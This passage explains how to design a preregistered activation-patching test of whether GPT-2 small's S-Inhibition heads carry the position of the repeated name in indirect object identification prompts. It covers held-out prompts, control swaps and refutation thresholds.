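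One test uses the prompts "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". The repeated name is listed second in the first prompt and first in the other. The test copies the outputs of the four S-Inhibition heads from the Anna prompt into the Mary prompt. If these heads carry the position of the repeated name, they should steer the Name Movers away from the first name, and the model should switch from "Mary" to "John". If they carry the name "Anna" instead, there is no reason to expect that switch.

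The researchers should set the thresholds in advance so that they can't adjust the claim to fit the results. They might predict that the model will switch for at least 80 per cent of prompts and count anything below 50 per cent as a refutation, though these numbers are a matter of judgement.

The held-out prompts should use names and sentence templates that were not used to find the circuit, with perhaps 1,000 prompts of each kind and separate results for each. One kind should separate repetition from giving, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John was handed a drink by", where the repeated name belongs to the person receiving the drink. The researchers first need to confirm that the intact model answers "Mary", since otherwise there is no correct behaviour to explain. They should also decide whether the claim covers sentences that repeat both names. Nainani and colleagues had to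 add connections to the published circuit for these sentences, so it would be unfair to include them without saying which version of the circuit is being tested.

Three controls would rule out other explanations:

- Copy the same heads' outputs from a prompt with different names in the same order, such as "When Paul and Anna went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". The model should still answer "Mary".
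- Copy the outputs of four randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The model should rarely switch.
- Repeat the main swap while holding the attention patterns of the Name Movers and their backups at their original values. This is a form of joint patching. Most of the effect should disappear, because the claim is that the S-Inhibition heads work by changing where those heads attend.

The claim would be wrong if the model switched its answer on fewer than half of the held-out prompts, or if swaps from prompts in the same order changed the answer about as often. If the answer still switched when the attention patterns were frozen, the S-Inhibition heads might still carry the position, but they would not be using it in the way the claim describes.

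Passing would support this account of what the heads do. To claim that the circuit performs the whole task as GPT-2 small does, researchers would also have to predict that it makes the same mistakes, and the published circuit fails that test under mean ablation. No result on IOI can refute the view that complex behaviour is beyond circuits. To refute it, researchers would need to plan similar tests for a behaviour such as rhyme planning and make predictions about poems they had not chosen for their clear results.
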